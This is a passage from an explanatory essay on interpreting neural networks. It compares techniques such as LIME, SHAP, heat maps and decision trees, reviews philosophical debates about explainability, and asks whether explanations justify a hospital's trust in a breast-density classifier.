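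| Technique | Coverage | Relation to the network | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local | Approximative | Altered copies may not resemble real inputs |
| SHAP | Local | Exact for the explained score, approximative for partly blanked inputs | Contributions can change sign with the reference |
| Gradient heat map | Local | Exact until a node switches, approximative beyond | Can be blank where a larger change would matter |
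| Distilled tree | Global | Approximative | Disagrees with the network on some inputs |
| Exact tree | Global | Isomorphic | Usually too large to read |

The remaining distinction, between total and partial interpretation, does little to separate these techniques, because which one a technique gives again depends on whether it is used to explain the label or the exact score.

### Internal features and circuits

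Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by finding its meaningful parts and tracing how they produce an output. A *feature* is an internal pattern that responds to something recognisable, such as a place name, and a *circuit* is a group of connected parts that does a particular job. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists *What is Interpretability?* among overviews of the "classical" work that came before this approach.

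Under one account, a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to parts that really exist in the network, trace an unbroken causal chain, and be falsifiable. LIME fails the second requirement because its linear model is not part of the network. A deduction from general laws would fail the third, although Erasmus and colleagues accept such deductions as explanations.

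Their most useful addition is a distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness measures how close an explanation comes to being "isomorphic" in the strictest sense, in which the steps must match too. The one-question rule for the two-pixel network is perfectly faithful in behaviour but leaves out both nodes.

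*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of language models, shows how the three pairs apply to this kind of work. The researchers trained a large set of features to replace some of the layers of a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. The resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the cases they tested. They then built a separate version for each prompt, which copies some internal values from the original's run on that prompt and adds a correction at each layer so that its final output matches the original's exactly. Finally, they removed the less important features to leave a graph that a person can read.

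Ameisen and colleagues do not use Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's terms, so the classification here is inferred from their method. The general replacement model is global and approximative, though it approximates rather weakly. The version for one prompt is local. It matches the output exactly and gives a new explanans for the same explanandum, so it is partial. Removing features makes it approximative again. Because the study falls into several categories, reporting only the last graph or only the exact match is misleading about how faithful the work is.

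The corrections also expose a weakness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure. Because the corrections restore the original network's intermediate values at every layer, the replacement model for one prompt matches them perfectly, however poor its features are. Ameisen and colleagues recognise that matching values do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they change features and check whether the original model responds as the replacement predicts. A claim of isomorphism needs this kind of test, because corrections fitted to one run do not account for how the network responds to a change.

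### Other ways of sorting techniques

LIME and gradient heat maps are both local and approximative in Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's scheme, but LIME needs only the network's outputs, while a gradient map normally needs its weights. A hospital that can send images to a vendor's program but cannot inspect it could use only LIME. Räz's typology captures this difference because it records which part of machine learning is used to explain. He classes saliency maps as using the model to explain a single output, and has a separate type for explanations that use only a model's responses to new data.

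Räz also considers contrasts. Someone may want to know why an image was classed as dense, or which small change would have altered the label, and these questions can have very different answers. The gradient for (0.9, 0.4) suggests that brightening the second pixel counts against "dense". But changing that pixel alone can't alter the label, since it would need a brightness above 1.08 and the maximum is 1. Darkening the first pixel to below a third would alter it. The three pairs don't distinguish between these two questions.

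Räz's types, however, do not distinguish explanations by accuracy. The four-leaf tree and the two-branch rule for |x| can both explain the same outputs by means of the same function, so they can share a type even though the tree is wrong almost everywhere. Only the distinction between approximative and isomorphic interpretation separates them.

Zhong's framework, published in October 2026, classifies each step of a technique rather than the whole technique. Each step has one of five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, additional analysis, or selecting and presenting the results to a particular audience. In LIME, altering the input and fitting the linear model are additional analysis. Reading a circuit counts as interpreting the model, and testing it by intervention counts as additional analysis.

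Placing a technique in the framework shows which steps are missing. For example, a SHAP score for an internal variable may be mathematically sound even though nobody has worked out what the variable means to a doctor. The framework also separates a rule the program actually follows from an identical-looking rule in a distilled tree. But it puts LIME and distilled trees in one family and leaves the difference in their coverage to an accompanying record. Zhong says that fitting a technique into the framework does not show that its explanations are faithful. The comparison with other frameworks rests on one person's coding of three chosen methods, so it is unknown whether other people would assign the roles the same way.

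Two of the works that discuss *What is Interpretability?* criticise it directly. Räz objects to its use of the deductive-nomological account because many poor explanations have that form, so showing that an explanation of a network has it proves little. For a fuller criticism he refers readers to another chapter of the same volume, probably Páez's. The objection does not affect the three pairs much, since they apply to any explanation with an explanans, a process and an explanandum. But it means that making a deduction easier to read may only make a poor explanation more readable.

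Beisbart and Räz call the paper's distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". They add that computer scientists do not normally have an explanation they want to interpret, but want to understand a model and its behaviour. This objection fits some techniques better than others. An exact tree and a gradient map both start from the weights, so in those cases there is a starting explanation to transform. Someone who runs LIME on a vendor's program has never seen the weights. The starting explanation exists, but only the vendor could write it down, and the user can compare it with LIME's explanation only through their outputs.

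## Judging whether an interpretation supports trust in a clinical system

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to rely on the breast-density classifier, and the vendor supplies a heat map with every rating. Before treating the heat map as a reason for trust, the hospital has to check that the network's ratings have an explanation and that the heat map makes this explanation clearer to the people who need it. It also has to check whether any approximation is accurate enough, and whether radiologists who see the map make better decisions.

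### Does complexity remove the explanation?

The argument that accuracy undermines trust assumes that complex networks are less explainable and that nobody can assess whether to trust a system that is not explainable. Erasmus and colleagues reject the first assumption with their indefeasibility thesis, which holds that added complexity does not make a phenomenon less explainable.

They defend the thesis for each of their four accounts of explanation, and the deductive case is the clearest. If a conclusion follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when we replace the law with several more detailed laws that together imply it. In the two-pixel network, for example, the label follows from the rule that the output is "dense" exactly when x₁ is greater than five-sixths of x₂. The weights imply this rule, so we can replace the rule with the weights. The deduction becomes longer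 but remains valid, as it does for a network with 18 layers.

Extra premises can still make an explanation worse. Someone could explain why a spoonful of salt dissolved and add that a magician had hexed it. The hex contributes nothing, but the deduction still works. It would fail only if a premise were false, such as a claim that only hexed salt dissolves. Similarly, adding parts to a mechanism does not stop it from being a mechanism.

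The defence is weaker for inductive-statistical explanations, because new evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable, whereas a valid deduction stays valid when premises are added. Erasmus and colleagues first write that if a *BRCA1* mutation made breast cancer less probable, it could not explain a patient's cancer. They later write that a fact that lowers the probability makes the explanation less successful but does not make the cancer less explainable. These statements are hard to reconcile. The problem affects their explanation of the classifier's success rate, but not their deductive explanation of a single rating. If a hospital's scanner differs from those used in training, high agreement with radiologists may no longer be probable, in which case the training procedure would no longer explain it.

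Erasmus and colleagues conclude that accurate and complex systems pose no special problem for trust if trust requires only explainability. They also agree that complexity makes explanations harder to understand. So if trust requires understanding, the original argument still applies, with "understandable" replacing "explainable" in both assumptions.

### The unificationist objection

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), Prasetya objected that the paper had left out an influential account of explanation on which the thesis is false. On Philip Kitcher's *unificationist* account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a statement of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. For example, Newton's laws supply a few patterns with blanks for masses, positions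 and velocities, and these yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

A set of patterns unifies more if it covers more kinds of phenomena, contains fewer patterns, and has stricter instructions for filling in the blanks. Prasetya grants that the breast-density classifier is strict, because only the pixel values of an image can fill its blanks. But it covers only breast images, and it needs the weights of all its nodes as premises. Prasetya concludes that it has too many premises for too narrow a range of conclusions, and adds that joining the weights into one enormous premise would be gerrymandering.

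The number of premises depends on what counts as a blank. Prasetya treats the planets' masses as values that fill blanks but the network's weights as premises. If the weights also fill blanks, a short pattern covers most of the network: each node adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. The same pattern covers many other networks, but it is much less strict, because with suitable weights it can approximate any continuous function. The objection then becomes that the pattern rules out too little.

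Erasmus and Brunet replied in the same year. They point out that Kitcher's explanations are deductions, and that Prasetya accepts the thesis for deductions. They argue that a deduction is still an explanation even if adding premises moves it from the most unifying set to a less unifying one.

They also argue that unification is a property of theories, so the right test is whether AI research as a whole reuses patterns. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce a network's error, works for many systems. The ResNet-18 design behind the density classifier can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories. Interpretation methods unify too, because engineers can use the same procedure to approximate many networks with decision trees.

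The first reply shows at most that a complicated derivation still explains something, but the thesis is that the phenomenon is no less explainable, which is a stronger claim. If explanation comes in degrees on Kitcher's account, as Prasetya holds, a less unifying derivation explains less. The second reply is a reasonable argument that AI research is unified to some degree, but it does not show that the weights of one classifier are a unifying explanation of its ratings.

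Prasetya has therefore shown that the thesis fails on at least one major account of explanation. Erasmus and Brunet accept Prasetya's suggestion to ask in what sense an AI system is explainable. The deductive sense is enough for the hospital's first check, because it gives the vendor a correct explanation to interpret.

### Who has to understand it?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher suspect that many demands for explainable AI are really demands for systems that clinicians, patients and perhaps the general public can all understand. For such a mixed audience, simplicity may be the only stand-in for understanding, and developers who aim for simplicity may produce weaker systems. Erasmus and colleagues propose that people instead demand interpretability, meaning a way to convert the explanation into one that a particular user finds easier to understand. A hospital could then keep the complex network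 and add a different interpretation for each kind of user.

For breast density, the users include patients. In 2022, Dontchos and colleagues counted 38 US states with laws requiring that patients be told if their mammograms show dense tissue. A woman who receives such a notice may want to know why, and a heat map made for radiologists is unlikely to help her understand.

Holm's argument in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023) also centers on patients. Some scholars hold that clinicians may use an opaque system once researchers have validated it as thoroughly as they would a drug. Holm accepts this for some decisions, but not for those that clinicians and patients should make together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that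 the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others.

The patient clearly needs reasons, but they need not be about the network. Reliable estimates of her chances under each treatment might help her more than an account of how the system ranked the treatments. Holm also stresses that the patient's own values have to enter the decision, and no interpretation of the network can supply those.

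Judging whether an interpretation works requires more than naming its user. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their framework can be used only after deciding which features of an explanation provide understanding. Without that decision, they write, "the success of an interpretation cannot be assessed". A vendor's heat map is therefore only a candidate interpretation until someone chooses a standard and tests with users whether the map meets it.

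De Regt's standard, seeing roughly what follows without calculating, suggests a practical test. Researchers could ask radiologists how the rating would change if part of a mammogram were darker, and compare the answers of those with and without the heat map. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this kind of prediction. Asking users how much they trust the system is a much poorer test. In a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, which the paper also cites, users reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were empty or genuine.

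### Is an approximation good enough?

LIME, SHAP and many heat maps give *post hoc explanations*, accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) call them rationalisations in *Justifiability and AI*. In their example, a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, and LIME fits a linear model that would also have refused him. Steve might then hear that a higher income would have got him the loan. But LIME would give another applicant, Stacey, different coefficients, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere.

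An explanation can give different coefficients for different people and still be true. In the two-pixel network, the first pixel's gradient is 2 for one image and 0 for another, and both are exactly right. A stronger objection is that LIME's coefficients may be wrong even for Steve. This objection applies to approximative interpretations but not to isomorphic ones, so the classification can be used to identify which techniques are open to it. For a real mammogram classifier, however, the exact tree is too large to read, so the hospital will usually have to choose among approximations.

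Babic and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system's use is *justifiable*, meaning that the way it distributes expected benefits and harms has an acceptable ethical justification. They argue that trust does not require understanding, since doctors trusted paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Understanding does not guarantee trust either, since people would stop trusting a perfectly transparent program for allocating donor organs if they learned that it penalised drivers of red sports cars.

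This proposal suits organ allocation better than mammogram rating, because moral reasons can justify a patient's place in a queue but cannot show that breast tissue is dense. They become relevant when the hospital decides how to use the rating, such as which women to offer an additional scan. Babic and colleagues also require the model to be reliable, and trust in a density rating depends mostly on that requirement.

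Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations by arguing that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientific models also simplify. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, which helps people understand real gases without being completely true of them. But scientists have tested where the gas law works and where it fails, and Holm accepts that post hoc methods still have to meet that standard.

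Hatherley and colleagues add that the "black box problem" is several problems, so an approximation may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If a heat map highlights a label in the corner of a mammogram, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the rating, but she learns less from a map that highlights breast tissue. Holm describes an "interpretability gap" in which the map shows which area mattered but not what about it mattered, and clinicians tend to assume that the model used the features they would have used.

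Approximations are less suitable for certifying that a system is free of bias. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations cannot reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious correlation, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner. A heat map that shows no obvious problem is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned the right features.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, ask whether a doctor can gain knowledge from an opaque system. In their example, a system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable but could malfunction, the doctor cannot check its output, and the stakes are high. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the doctor's belief could easily be false from the doctor's own perspective, so if it turns out to be true, the doctor has been lucky and does not have knowledge.

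The argument is compatible with the paracetamol example, although the two seem to conflict, because a doctor can reasonably rely on a treatment or a prediction without *knowing* that it is right for this patient. The argument applies less to breast density than to recurrence, because a radiologist can grade density herself from the mammogram, but nobody can tell by looking at a patient whether her cancer will return.

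An interpretation could reduce the role of luck only if it would look different when the system malfunctioned. The experiments with randomised weights showed that some heat maps fail this requirement. A vendor can run the same test on its own product by scrambling the network's later layers and checking whether the maps change. If they don't, that is a good reason to reject them, though a change would not prove that the maps are accurate.

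### Does it improve decisions?

The most direct clinical evidence that Hatherley and colleagues offer is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced its output than when it did not. Experts who saw the highlighting were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

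Hatherley and colleagues also cite less encouraging experiments. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes increased *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people working with AI sometimes performed worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues present these as findings about human-AI teams in general, so they may not apply to radiologists. By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance.

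The arithmetic below uses invented acceptance rates to show why results might differ. Suppose a radiologist has to accept or reject a rating of "dense" or "not dense". Because there are only two possible ratings, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer.

| Explanation | Correct ratings accepted | Wrong ratings accepted | Final accuracy if the model is 90% accurate | Final accuracy if the model is 70% accurate |
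|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Informative | 95% | 40% | 91.5% | 84.5% |

With the more accurate model, the persuasive explanation improves the final result even though the radiologist now catches only one in ten of the model's errors instead of four in ten. With the less accurate model, the same explanation makes the final result worse. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore support using an explanation that makes radiologists less careful. The hospital should ask how often radiologists accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues' result is encouraging mainly because the experts became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

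It may also matter whether radiologists make their own judgement before they see the system's. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users record their own judgement first. The radiologists who used the density classifier in the clinic saw its rating first. Reversing the order would take them some extra time, but it would make their agreement with the model more informative.

A hospital can also base its trust on measured performance. In a before-and-after study, Dontchos and colleagues measured how density ratings changed when two of three sites adopted a model in 2018. They reported confidence intervals for the results but did not test explanations.

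| Site | Change in the odds of a "dense" rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, with model | 7% lower | 1% to 14% lower |
| Community, with model | 19% lower | 7% to 30% lower |
| Community, without model | 13% higher | 1% to 27% higher |

If the third site shows what would have happened without the model, the model lowered the odds of a dense rating by about 18% and 28% at the other two, but that is a big assumption to base on one site. The change also sounds larger when expressed in odds. If 45 of every 100 mammograms had been rated dense before, a 19% fall in the odds would leave about 40.

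Dontchos and colleagues' abstract does not identify the model, but it was probably the one that Erasmus and colleagues discuss. Lehman was an author of both studies. Physics World's *Deep learning algorithm identifies dense tissue in mammograms* reports that the earlier model went into use at Massachusetts General Hospital in January, which must be January 2018. Gastounioti and colleagues report that its developers later introduced it at a partner site.

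The study shows that a model can change radiologists' ratings without an explanation, but fewer "dense" ratings are an improvement only if the right women lose the label. A better test is how many cancers are found among the women selected for more imaging. AJMC (2026), a US managed-care publication, reports a comparison of breast density with Mirai, a deep-learning model that estimates breast cancer risk. Selecting women by density alone would send 41.4% of exams for additional imaging and capture 46.0% of the cancers, while selecting them by Mirai's risk estimate would flag 22.7% of exams and capture 49.1%.

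These figures support Mirai without anyone having to understand its weights, although researchers still need to test the approach prospectively. They also set a harder standard for interpretations. To show that a heat map adds anything, researchers would have to run a trial in which radiologists use the same model with and without the map, then compare how many cancers they find and how many unnecessary scans they order.
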